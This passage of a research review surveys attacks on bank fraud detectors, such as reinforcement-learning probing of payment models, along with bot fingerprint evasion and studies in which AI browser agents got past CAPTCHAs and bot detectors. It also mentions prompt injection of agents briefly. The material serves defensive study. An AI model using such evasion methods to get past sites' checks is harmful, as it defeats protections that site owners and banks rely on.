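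These limits can greatly change the result of a security test. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked the same models with and without them. Attack methods developed for images nudge many numbers at once, which can produce an impossible record, such as a payment that is 60% one card brand and 40% another. On loan records, where the models predicted default, an attack that ignored the rules for valid records left an average of 3.7 usable successes once the impossible records were discarded. When the researchers built the rules into the search and let it change only the features an attacker could influence, it found about 2,832. On online payments, building in the rules also produced more successful attacks, but barring changes to features outside the attacker's control suppressed them again, so the model's safety depended heavily on that restriction.

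### Every payment is also a test

In computer security, a query is an input that an attacker submits to see how a system responds. Someone attacking an image classifier can often submit thousands of altered pictures, study the responses and use only the best picture in the real attack. A card thief cannot practice first, because every payment is both a test of the system and an attempt to steal. If the payment is approved, the thief gets goods or money and learns that this kind of payment can pass, but if it is refused, the thief may lose the use of the card.

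Thieves therefore lose cards while learning what the system accepts. A thief who loses 40 of 50 cards trying new methods has only ten left to use on what he learned, but one who never explores may keep repeating a method that rarely works. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

The responses are also hard to interpret. The bank may refuse a payment because of a low balance or a hand-written rule rather than the model's score. An approval isn't final either, because investigators may review the payment later and block the card. The bank may judge the same purchase differently on two cards with different histories, so what a thief learns from one card may not hold for the next. Meanwhile, the bank updates its model, and its automatic checks limit how quickly anyone can use a card.

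A thief with enough cards could avoid some of these obstacles. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) imagine one with unlimited cards, who could study the system using each card only once and finish before the model changed. They leave open how many cards a realistic attack would need.

A thief has more freedom than someone attacking an image classifier in one respect, because a fraudulent payment does not have to look natural. The thief has no original to preserve and can choose the amount and time from scratch. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, were more cautious and tried to craft fraud cases that human operators would find hard to notice. That makes sense where staff read a large share of the cases, as they may with insurance claims, but it makes much less sense for card payments.

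### Learning a classifier from yes and no

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how much an adversary can learn from a classifier's yes-or-no answers. Their adversary starts with one flagged and one accepted example, and can submit any input to see whether the classifier flags it. The adversary has an ideal input, such as the spam email that would sell the most, and each departure from it makes an input less useful. The goal is to find an accepted input that is nearly as useful as the best accepted one. Finding one can take much less information than reconstructing the whole classifier.

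Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear classifiers, which, like the naive Bayes spam filter, compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the adversary can work out their relative weights from the classifier's answers. The adversary finds an input very close to the threshold and measures how far each feature has to move before the answer changes. If one unit of feature A has the same effect as four units of feature B, A has four times the weight. Even if A costs three times as much per unit, getting accepted by changing A costs less. Lowd and Meek proved that an adversary can get within any chosen percentage of the lowest possible cost this way. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which roughly means that it stays manageable as features are added.

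Features that are either present or absent, such as words in an email, are harder to learn about. Finding out whether a particular feature can ever affect the answer is NP-hard, but the adversary doesn't need to find out. The adversary starts from the accepted example and undoes changes, or replaces two changes with one, for as long as the classifier still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, the final input has at most twice the minimum number of changes. They also showed that no such guarantee holds for classifiers in general. If a classifier accepts only two inputs and the adversary knows the one that needs more changes, the adversary can find the other only by a lucky guess or an impossibly long search.

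To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated an adversary who knew only a list of English words. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the adversary could not get started because it never found a change that altered the filter's answer. In the remaining runs, the typical disguise took at most 17% more changes than the minimum needed, and none took over 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. They had not designed the method to save queries, and thought that knowledge of the field could reduce the number considerably.

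A spammer can send thousands of emails to a test account, but a card thief would have to attempt thousands of real payments on stolen cards. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can submit any combination of features, while a thief cannot choose the spending history that accompanies a payment. The proofs cover linear classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, but banks combine rules with models that are often not linear, and retrain them. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when the answers are unreliable, when queries are too expensive, and when the operator retrains the classifier before the adversary can use what they have learned.

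### An attack that learns from each payment

Lunghi and colleagues designed the FRAUD-RLA attack for a thief who cannot run a separate round of tests before starting the fraud. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In each round, the program receives only those features of a new transaction that the thief would know. It then picks values for the features the thief can control, at random but with some values more likely than others. A simulated detection engine approves or blocks the payment. An approval earns a reward of 1 and a block earns 0, and the program adjusts the probabilities to favour choices that earned rewards. The attack requires no data in advance and no access to the bank's model or the card's history.

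The detection engine combined a machine-learning model with a rule that blocked any payment with a feature value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. The model was either a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote on each case, or a neural network, which passes the features through several layers of weighted sums. For comparison, the researchers simulated a mimicry attack by a thief who has a sample of genuine payments and imitates their controllable features. This gave the thief more information than FRAUD-RLA had. The researchers tried several versions of mimicry and used the best as the baseline.

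These are the shares of payments that the engine approved, averaged over the first 4,000 attempts for FRAUD-RLA:

| Data and limits on the attacker | Random forest: FRAUD-RLA | Random forest: best baseline | Neural network: FRAUD-RLA | Neural network: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated payments, attacker controls every feature | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Generated payments, customer and merchant aggregates fixed | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
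| Real card payments, attacker controls every feature | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Real card payments, attacker controls a quarter of the features | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

The test on generated payments with fixed aggregates most closely matches the situation of an ordinary card thief. Against the neural network, FRAUD-RLA had an average success rate of 0.79 over its first 300 attempts, which means about 63 payments were blocked. Only about 120 were blocked in all 4,000 attempts, so about half of the failures came in the first 300, and later payments nearly always passed. Against the random forest, about 2,900 of the 4,000 payments failed, and the attack did little better than mimicry.

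Before the attack, the two models seemed equally good: the forest caught 82% of ordinary generated frauds and the network 81%. They may have differed under attack because the network approved transactions with certain values of the controllable features almost regardless of the card's history, while the forest kept giving weight to the history. Lunghi and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, hidden features protect a bank only to the extent that its model relies on them.

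The forest's advantage varied greatly between datasets and was much smaller on the real card payments (last row of the table). The researchers also tested FRAUD-RLA on artificial classification problems in which the attacker controlled a quarter of the features. Its success rate against the forest was about 1% to 7% where the two classes were well separated and 61% where they overlapped. Real frauds often resemble genuine payments, so the higher figure may be more relevant to banks.

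Several simplifications limit how far these results apply to real systems. For example, Lunghi and colleagues balanced their datasets so that fraud was about as common as genuine payments. This affects the detector, though not the attack directly. The forest's precision and recall on the generated data imply that it flagged about 4% of genuine payments. At a real base rate of fraud, that would produce too many false alarms for investigators to handle, so a bank would have to raise the threshold for flagging payments and let more fraud through.

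Other simplifications helped the attacker. The engine returned each decision immediately, was never retrained and worked without investigators. The reward also counted approved payments regardless of their amounts, so a payment of one euro was worth as much as one of a thousand.

The real payments were made by European cardholders in September 2013. Their publishers had mathematically mixed the original features, so Lunghi and colleagues could not tell which ones a thief would control and assigned them to the three groups at random. The results therefore show how well the attack works when a thief cannot control many of the features, but not what a thief could achieve by choosing an amount and a time. The researchers say that FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to any real system, because it would have to handle limits on payment frequency and categories such as merchant type.

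### Earlier attacks on a bank's fraud engine

Before FRAUD-RLA, the main experiments gave the attacker data to practise on. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) used data from one of the largest Italian banks to simulate fraudsters who imitated customers' normal behaviour. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) gave the attacker an old set of bank transactions and a month of the victim's history, which malware on the victim's device could have collected. The attacker trained a stand-in for the bank's detector and sent only the transfers that the stand-in accepted. An attacker with a stand-in doesn't have to explore on the real system, but has to get the data first.

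This experiment used about a million genuine online bank transfers from one banking group, in two sets from 2012–13 and 2014–15. The bank had supplied no confirmed frauds, so experts helped construct artificial ones. The attacker could freely choose only the amount and time of each transfer. The simulated bank could investigate the 1% of transfers with the highest scores.

The table shows the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the bank's model. The ranges cover three attack plans, with five to twenty intended transfers per victim:

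| Bank's detector | Recall on ordinary artificial frauds | Attacker's transfers that passed | Attacks that the bank noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost, a sequence of trees that correct each other's errors | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression, a linear classifier | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer, in use at the bank | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

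Most of the attacker's transfers passed even the random forest, but the bank noticed most of the attacks because it needed to catch only one transfer from each series. Carminati and colleagues considered the method too risky for a real criminal to use against the forest, and thought the necessary bank data would be very hard to obtain. Banksealer's poor result may understate its performance, because the researchers had to keep the bank's settings and could not tune it as they did the other detectors. The paper's abstract reports that 60% to 100% of fraudulent transfers passed, but the lowest rate in its detailed results is 45%, for a detector that learns from analysts' feedback.

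Partial knowledge of the bank's system made little difference. Against the neural network, 85% to 89% of the transfers passed when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and 85% to 93% passed when the attacker knew how the bank computed its features. An attacker with an exact copy of the model was never caught, because the attacker could test each transfer on the copy and hold back any it flagged. Against the random forest, this attacker sent only about a third of the planned transfers.

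Attacks borrowed from image research often failed against models other than the one they targeted. Two of the three methods that Carminati and colleagues tried evaded the targeted model in over 98% of cases, but only 16% of the resulting frauds also evaded a different model. Even this test assumed an insider who could write the aggregated features directly into the bank's system.

Random forests were harder to evade than neural networks in both the 2020 experiments and FRAUD-RLA, even though the two used different data and kinds of attack. XGBoost, which is also built from decision trees, did only slightly better than the neural network, so these results don't show that tree-based models are safe in general. Zeng and colleagues found that the ranking of model types can change with the rules of the test.

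An attacker's success also depends on whose account they use. Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) studied this in *FRAUDability*, using more than three million purchases by over 500,000 customers of a real e-commerce platform. They inserted simulated frauds into customers' histories, recorded which ones a detector missed, and trained a model to predict how poorly the detector would protect each customer. Choosing the accounts with the weakest predicted protection raised the attacker's success rate by 58% for randomly inserted frauds and by 19% for frauds already tailored to the detector. An attacker can choose accounts this way only if they have observed the accounts' earlier purchases.

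Doytshman and colleagues also describe an earlier attack in which researchers cut the precision of the fraud detector at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, from nearly 90% to as low as 20%.

### What real fraudsters are known to do

In all of these experiments, researchers acted as the fraudsters. The evidence about actual criminals mostly concerns a simpler task, card testing, in which they try stolen or guessed card details to see which ones belong to a live account. *The 3DS Oracle* (Faisal and Dibya, 2026) reports that criminals sell card testing as a service. A Mastercard patent application describes fraudsters who use a payment system's responses to tell real accounts from guesses.

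A thief who tests cards learns from yes-or-no answers whether a card account exists, but not which purchases the bank's fraud model will approve on it. Faisal and Dibya do not estimate how common the paid services are or how often the cards those services identify lead to successful fraud.

In a 2026 article, the payments news site PYMNTS reports that fraudsters run card testing and scams with readily available software and can change an attack faster than a bank can rewrite a conventional rule. The claim is plausible, but the article gives no figures, and it features Paul Chang, head of payment networks at Amazon's cloud business AWS, which sells technology to banks. The claim is also about hand-written rules. A fraudster can change tactics after a refusal without knowing anything about the model behind it.

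The FRAUD-RLA paper cites earlier work from the same research group suggesting that the cardholder's past behaviour doesn't influence how most fraudsters first use a stolen card. This fits a threat model in which the thief can't see the cardholder's past transactions, but thieves could still learn from refusals as they go.

Zeng and colleagues cite worldwide card fraud losses of $33.41 billion for 2024, but the total does not show how much was taken by thieves who had studied a bank's responses and how much by thieves whose ordinary-looking purchases happened to pass. Fraudsters who persuade customers to send the money themselves have less need to study the model.

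Evidence of criminals deliberately probing a particular fraud model is therefore thin. FRAUD-RLA and the bank-transfer experiments show that such an attack can work under simplified conditions, but neither documents a criminal using one. A stronger test would compare fraud attempts before and after a bank changed its model without announcing it. If thieves at that bank alone soon switched from payments the new model refused to ones it approved, they would probably be responding to the model. A new shopping season, by contrast, would affect other banks as well. Banks have the records to make this comparison, but confidentiality limits the sharing of results in fraud research, as Lunghi and colleagues noted in 2023. Attacks tailored to a particular model may therefore be more common than the published evidence suggests.

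## Can websites still tell bots from people?

Evidence about real evasion is easier to collect on websites than in payments because companies openly sell bot traffic. Researchers can buy it and test commercial detectors against bots built for profit, as well as against their own simulations. They now also have to study AI agents, which use ordinary browsers and often work for customers the site's owner wants to serve.

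### Four kinds of evidence

A website can learn about a visitor from the network connection, the browser, traces of automation software, and behaviour on the page.

The network connection gives a website its first evidence about a visitor. The site can look up the visitor's IP address to see whether it belongs to a home or a data centre, but the address alone is weak evidence because some bot operators route their traffic through home connections. When the visitor opens an encrypted connection, their software also sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of this list depend on the software, so a simple script that identifies itself as Chrome may send a list that Chrome never sends.

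Once the page loads, a script can read the browser's version, screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Together these properties form a browser fingerprint, which is often distinctive enough to recognise a device. But a bot can report false values.

Programs such as Selenium and Playwright let a script drive a real browser, typically to test a website. By default, a browser controlled this way has properties that an ordinary one lacks. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular websites with four browser configurations and found that 46% of the sites checked for such properties. Far fewer blocked the visitor. The block rate was about 15% for headless Chromium, which runs without a visible window, and 7% for the other configurations. Three-quarters of the blocks that affected only the headless browser were due to its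 request headers, the short description of itself that a browser sends with every request. Many sites therefore gather more evidence than they use for blocking. The block rate also varied widely with the company serving the site's traffic, at 37% for Cloudflare and 26% for its competitor Akamai.

Websites can look for signs of a bot in a visitor's behaviour, such as typing rhythm, scrolling and pointer movement. This evidence takes time to collect, so a site has the least of it when it decides whether to let a visitor in. A social network can watch an account for months, but a shop may have only a few seconds to judge a visitor.

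### Why contradictions give bots away

A bot can falsify any one browser property, but making all of them agree is hard. Manufacturers sell a limited number of devices, and each has a limited number of configurations, so a bot that changes its properties one at a time soon reports a combination that no real device has.

Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this idea in *FP-Inconsistent*. They needed traffic they knew was automated. Some earlier studies had treated a commercial detector's verdicts as the truth, which left no way to count the bots it missed. Venugopalan and colleagues instead set up a honey site, a website that exists only to record its visitors, and bought traffic from 20 sellers who promised visits that would look real. They gave each seller a different secret web address on the site, so every request to that address had to come from that seller's bots.

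The usual buyers of bot traffic are website owners who want to charge advertisers for views that no person made. These bots only have to load a page. Unlike a program that tests stolen passwords, they do nothing suspicious, so the site has to recognise them by their characteristics rather than their actions.

Between September and November 2023, the honey site received 507,080 requests, and two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, classified each one. DataDome missed 44.56% of the requests and BotD missed 52.93%. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) DataDome advertises 99% accuracy and BotD 99.5%. Those claims might hold for everyday traffic, in which many bots make little effort to hide, but they clearly don't hold for traffic sold as undetectable.

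The results also varied widely between sellers. One seller got 75% of its requests past DataDome but only 10% past BotD, while the largest got 44% past DataDome and 72% past BotD. Over 80% of all requests came from networks on public lists of suspected bot sources, so IP addresses did not explain the misses. But using browser properties alone, Venugopalan and colleagues could predict BotD's verdict with 98% accuracy and DataDome's with 82%. A single group of properties was almost enough to determine BotD's verdict. The neural network in the FRAUD-RLA experiments may have had a similar weakness, if it approved some payments almost regardless of the card's history.

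The same requests were full of contradictions. Visitors that claimed to use iPhones reported 83 screen sizes, although real iPhones have only 12. One seller had promised visitors from Europe, and over 99% of its network addresses matched European time zones, but only 56% of the browsers were set to one. Other contradictions appeared over time. The site gave each new device a cookie, a small file with a random number, to recognise it when it returned. The device that sent the most requests under one cookie kept reporting different types of processor.

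Venugopalan and colleagues turned such observations into rules by first grouping related properties, such as those that describe the screen. Within each group, they counted how many values of one property occurred with each value of another. An iPhone always supports the same number of simultaneous touches, so it is suspicious if supposed iPhones report many different numbers. The researchers started with the most varied pairs, checked which combinations were impossible, and wrote a rule for each impossible combination. Other rules flag a device whose fixed properties change between visits, or an address whose time zone suddenly changes.

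The rules caught 48% of the requests that DataDome had missed and 45% of those that BotD had missed. With the rules added, about 23% of all the bot requests would still have got past DataDome and about 29% past BotD. When the researchers derived the rules from 80% of the requests and tested them on the rest, detection fell by less than half a percentage point, but both sets came from the same sellers.

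The rules wrongly flagged about 70 of 2,206 requests from students, a false positive rate of 3.16%. Venugopalan and colleagues suspect that some students were experimenting with tools that disguise the browser. A busy shop could hardly refuse one in 32 honest requests, so these flags are better used to trigger a further check.

None of the sellers had seen the rules when they sent the traffic. The rules are now public, and a seller can correct any contradiction the rules check for. Correcting one is probably easy, but keeping dozens of properties consistent on every visit takes more work, so the method makes manipulation harder. The experiment doesn't show how much harder, or how long the rules would remain effective. An earlier experiment that Venugopalan and colleagues cite gives some idea of the risk. A machine-learning detector caught simple bots with 95% precision and 97% recall, but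 its accuracy fell to 55% against bots that changed their fingerprints.

### CAPTCHAs, then and now

A site that is unsure about a visitor can present a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes how these tests moved over two decades from distorted text to pictures, sounds and small games as software became able to solve many of the older ones. Bot operators also paid people in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve the puzzles, so a site could not be sure that a visitor was human even if no software could solve its puzzle.

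Many newer CAPTCHAs show no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 runs in the background, using signals such as cookies and pointer movements to give each visitor a score. In effect, it is another bot detector, so it also depends on evidence that a bot cannot easily fake.

In May 2025, interactive puzzles still separated people from AI agents quite well. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of puzzle, including sliders and clicking items in the right order, and the best agent scored 53.3 percentage points below humans. That result is already out of date as a guide to what agents can do on real sites.

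In January and February 2026, Fayolle and colleagues put different defences in front of copies of a test site and sent in 12 tools. A tool succeeded if it reached the page and correctly submitted a form. The table counts the tools that got through with at least one of the models or settings tried:

| Defence | Simple scrapers (of 3) | Browser automation programs (of 3) | AI agents (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
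| robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Anubis, which makes the visitor's machine do a calculation | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| reCAPTCHA v3, a background score | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile, a background check | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA that the visitor has to solve | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cloudflare's free bot-blocking settings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Prosopo and Anubis, with robots.txt and a filter on declared names | 0 | 0 | 3 |
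| Turnstile and Cloudflare's free settings, with the same two additions | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence, including both combinations. Success also depended on the underlying model. Claude for Chrome solved the Prosopo challenge with one model, but with another it found the right place on the screen and failed to click. Cloudflare's free settings did poorly partly because the researchers' local tools used university IP addresses with a good reputation.

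A solved CAPTCHA is therefore no longer good evidence of a human visitor, but CAPTCHAs can still keep out simpler software. Agents cost more to run than scrapers because each agent needs a full browser and a language model. Fayolle and colleagues think these costs currently limit large-scale abuse by agents to well-funded operators, but they expect the gap to narrow. A CAPTCHA that forces an attacker to switch from scripts to agents still raises the manipulation cost, even if it stops none of the agents.

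### How well do detectors recognise AI agents?

An agent that gets past a site's defences can still be distinguishable from a person. Fayolle and colleagues could identify every agent they tested from evidence that the defences had not used. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) and *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) report similar results. Between them, the three teams covered commercial agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Manus, and open-source ones such as Browser Use, Skyvern and AutoGen. All three teams trained classifiers to separate agents from people and to identify the particular agent.

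| | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Sessions | 1,000 per agent | 1,383 in total, including people and older bots | 30 per agent |
| Human comparison | 546 sessions by 56 students on their own computers | The researchers, on two Linux machines | 30 people, on a researcher's laptop |
| Evidence | Browser, behaviour | Network, browser | Request timing, network, request headers, behaviour |
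| Best result | F1 of 1.00 | Accuracy of 99.3% | Accuracy of 100% |
| Tested on agents unseen in training? | No | No | No |
| Tested on agents that tried to hide? | No | Only with built-in stealth modes | No |

(F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and 1 is a perfect score.)

Wang and colleagues asked agents and students to book a flight, shop, and write in a forum on a test site. With 418 browser features, their classifier reached an F1 of 0.82. Several agents run in the same browser and had identical fingerprints when they were on the same computer. With only 50 behavioural features, the F1 was 0.999. The agents' pointers jumped to each target without crossing the space in between. Some agents pasted text or filled in a field directly, and those that typed usually left only a few milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed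 one key before releasing the previous one.

Behaviour depended heavily on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for behaviour alone dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser features brought it back to at least 0.93. In some of the errors, the classifier presumably mistook one agent for another, which matters little to a site that only needs to tell whether a visitor is human. The combined classifier also needed about a minute of activity to come close to its best performance.

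Fayolle and colleagues used no behavioural data, so their method can work from a single page visit. The network address alone identified the visitor's software with 60% accuracy, and the encryption list alone did so with 45%. The two together reached 81%, the browser fingerprint alone 93%, and everything combined 99.3%. Agents running in a company's data centre were the easiest to recognise because they tend to use the same kind of machine every time. An agent on its owner's computer shares the owner's network address and often sends the same encryption list as the owner's browser.

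Some of these agents offer a stealth mode, and turning it on often made them easier to detect. One disguised its browser version but left other properties unchanged, and reported a value for one setting that does not exist in the standard. The kinds of contradictions that exposed the purchased bots of 2023 still exposed agents in 2026. But the classifier had been trained on examples of these same stealth modes.

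In this test, the human visits came from the same two machines as the local agents, so hardware cannot explain the difference between them. But the test shows little about how the classifier would treat the many other devices that people use.

Kang and colleagues designed pages to bring out differences between agents, such as one with a button that appears only when the pointer passes over a panel. Behaviour alone gave perfect accuracy, compared with 86% for the timing of requests, 82% for request headers and 77% for the encrypted connection. The result held when they removed features that might identify the computer instead of the agent. However, the features recorded which pages a visitor had reached, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs, so the perfect score may partly reflect the layout of the test site. The test also had only 30 human sessions, so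 a classifier that got them all right could still mistake about 10% of people for bots.

Kang and colleagues did not test their method against anyone trying to defeat it, although the abstract of *Whose Agent Are You?* calls it "a robust approach". Their threat model covers an agent that gives a false browser name and knows nothing about the detector's features. They argue that imitating a person on every layer at once would take a lot of effort, especially for the encrypted connection, but leave testing this to future work. They also did not test new versions of the agents. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent designed to avoid detection got past most of the bot defences it met, although its behaviour still differed from a person's in some ways.

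The near-perfect figures were therefore measured on agents whose developers had no reason to disguise them. Dalvi and colleagues' ordinary spam filter also worked well until spammers responded to it. A developer who wanted an agent to look human could start by removing its pointer jumps, which are among the strongest signals in FP-Agent. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which such signals weaken.

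### From "human or program?" to "authorised or not?"

Even a perfect bot score could not distinguish an agent that buys two concert tickets for its owner from a program that buys two thousand for resale, because both are automated. To treat them differently, the ticket seller needs to know who runs the agent, whom it is acting for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025, according to Cloudflare's own count, which Wang and colleagues cite. Most of these bots collect or look up text, and the figure does not show how many were agents shopping for a customer.

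Shops and banks have the same difficulty with payments. Their fraud detectors check for an unfamiliar device, an odd location or an unusually fast checkout. When an agent in a data centre does the shopping, the shop sees the agent's machine instead of the customer's. In Fayolle and colleagues' test, 88% of the addresses that ChatGPT Agent used belonged to hosting companies. Signs that used to suggest a thief now also fit an honest customer who uses an agent. A shop loses sales if it refuses all such payments, but accepting them gives thieves a new way to pass as ordinary customers.

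Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and tested them against their seven agents. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare recognised it because it identified itself. Their own classifier recognised all seven agents, but the comparison favours it because it had trained on those agents on the same site. The test also did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

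### Signed identity for agents

Well-behaved bots have long given their names in the request headers, but any program can copy a name. Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, adds a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake. It works as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address of its own.
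2. When the agent sends a request, its software uses the private key to sign selected parts of it, including the name of the site and an expiry time.
3. The software attaches the signature to the request, along with a pointer to the public key.
4. The website, or an intermediary such as Cloudflare, fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature, that the signed parts are unchanged and that the signature has not expired.
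5. The site decides what this company's agents may do. It might let them read pages and place orders, for example, but not create accounts.

A valid signature proves that someone with the company's private key recently signed this request for this site. The site can then set a limit for that company, complain to it or stop accepting its agents, none of which it could do with an anonymous bot.

The signature does not prove that the agent is doing what its owner asked. Wang and colleagues mention prompt injection, in which a malicious page contains text that an agent mistakes for instructions. The agent's requests after such an attack still have valid signatures. A missing signature does not show that a visitor is human either, because signing is voluntary. According to Wang and colleagues, Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern do not take part, and agents that do can choose which requests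 to sign.

Whether agents sign their requests depends on how sites treat them. In Fayolle and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Agent identified itself with signature headers, but Cloudflare's Turnstile still left it waiting indefinitely at the check. If sites block agents that identify themselves and miss the rest, developers do best to keep their agents anonymous. Signing benefits them only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones, which requires sites to recognise unsigned agents. Wang and colleagues therefore see detection as a necessary fallback for signatures.

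The payment networks have extended the idea from site visits to payments. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in 2025, follow broadly the same steps. The network first approves the agent. The cardholder then registers a card and gives the agent permission to use it. Mastercard's scheme replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to that agent and that permission. In Visa's scheme, the agent signs its requests to the shop, and the shop checks the signature with a key that Visa vouches for. The shop can then recognise an approved agent, and the payment can include information linking it to a particular cardholder's permission.

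A valid signature and token give a bank more information than a bot score could, but they don't establish whether the right person gave the permission. A thief who registered a stolen card with an approved agent would make payments with valid signatures and a valid token, from a machine that looks exactly like the one honest customers use. The bank would have to catch the thief at registration, or later from the purchases themselves. An agent can also stay within its permission and buy something its owner did not want. The signature then helps establish who sent the order, but not who should bear the loss.

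## How reliable is the detection of automated social media accounts?

Social media accounts leave a longer record than website visits, and outsiders can also study it if the posts are public. As on websites, automation alone does not show harm, since some automated accounts are harmless, such as those that post weather warnings.

Research on "social bots" often runs three questions together. An account is automated if software does at least some of the posting, deceptive if it misleads people about who runs it, and coordinated if it acts with other accounts towards a shared goal. These properties can occur separately:

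| Example | Automated? | Deceptive? | Coordinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that posts its own art and says it is a program | Yes | No | No |
| Software that runs a thousand invented people, all promoting one politician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid staff who write under false names for the same client | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fans who agree to post a slogan at the same hour | No | No | Yes |

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a bot as a wholly or partly automated account, because automation is easier to establish objectively than intent. According to Social Media Today, however, Twitter's rules allowed automation itself and banned misuses of it, such as pushing a topic into the trending list.

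The difference became important in 2022, when Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter and relied on Botometer, a widely used public detector, to dispute the company's claim that bots made up less than 5% of its monetizable users. Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* reports that Kai-Cheng Yang, one of Botometer's developers, pointed out that Twitter was counting spam and false accounts, which only partly overlap with the accounts Botometer looks for.

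### What a detector measures

Botometer, developed at Indiana University, evaluates accounts one at a time. Its fourth version, described in *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), collects an account's 200 most recent tweets and other people's tweets that mention it, then computes more than 1,000 features. Some describe the profile, such as the account's age or whether it still has the default picture. Others describe the wording and emotional tone of the tweets, the intervals between them, and the account's connections to other users. Random forests, trained on accounts that researchers have labelled as human or bot, then vote on which group the account resembles. This produces a score from 0 to 1, which the website displays on a scale from 0 to 5.

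The person running a bot can easily change some of these features, such as the photograph and biography, but real followers take time to attract. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three waves of bots. Until about 2011, bots had bare profiles and few followers. The next wave had fuller profiles, but the bots often followed one another, which exposed them as a group. By about 2016, a third wave had real followers and stolen photographs, and mixed a few promotional messages with many harmless ones.

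### What the newer spambots got past in 2017

In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues measured how well people, Twitter and the detectors of the time identified the third wave of spambots. The results are dated, but they quantify the effect of adaptation.

One group of 991 bots worked for a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. Their profiles had stolen photographs and invented biographies, and they had thousands of connections, mostly to genuine users. They tweeted quotations, songs and videos a few times a day. They also all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. A second group advertised a phone app, and a third advertised products on Amazon.

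The researchers paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, with at least three people judging each one. These users recognised 91% of the older spambots but only 24% of the newer ones. The 91% is partly due to selection, because contributors had to pass a test that included older spambots. Twitter also caught few of the newer spambots. Between 95% and 99.6% of them were still active years after their creation, about the same as for genuine accounts (96.5%). Twitter had suspended 73% of a set of purchased fake followers and 99% of one older group of spambots, but only 9% of another.

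The detectors' recall depended on the group of bots and on the method:

| Detector | What it examines | Recall on the Rome bots | Recall on the Amazon bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot, the early Botometer | Single accounts | 21% | 95% |
| Chao Yang's 2013 classifier, designed for evolving spambots | Single accounts | 17% | 41% |
| Ahmed and Abulaish's clustering method, modified by the researchers | Groups | 94% | 94% |
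| Digital DNA, the researchers' own method | Groups | 97% | 86% |

Digital DNA encodes each account's actions as a string of characters and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. It can therefore detect a bot that looks human by itself but does the same job as hundreds of others. But the comparison favoured such methods, because the researchers had labelled the newer bots by looking for similar behaviour across accounts. Both the labelling and the detector could have missed a bot that behaved unlike the rest.

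Group methods detect coordination and infer automation from it. Cresci warns that they can mistake highly coordinated people for bots and miss small groups of bots that coordinate only loosely. They could wrongly flag the fans in the first table as bots.

### How simple rules matched leading models

Later detectors trained on these and similar datasets often reported nearly perfect results. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, investigated whether the credit belonged to the detectors or to the datasets. They took 11 public Twitter datasets and fitted a decision tree with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions to each. They also trained random forests on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. These are the results for five of them:

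| Dataset left out or tested | Levels in the simple tree | Accuracy of the simple tree | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy after training on the other datasets |
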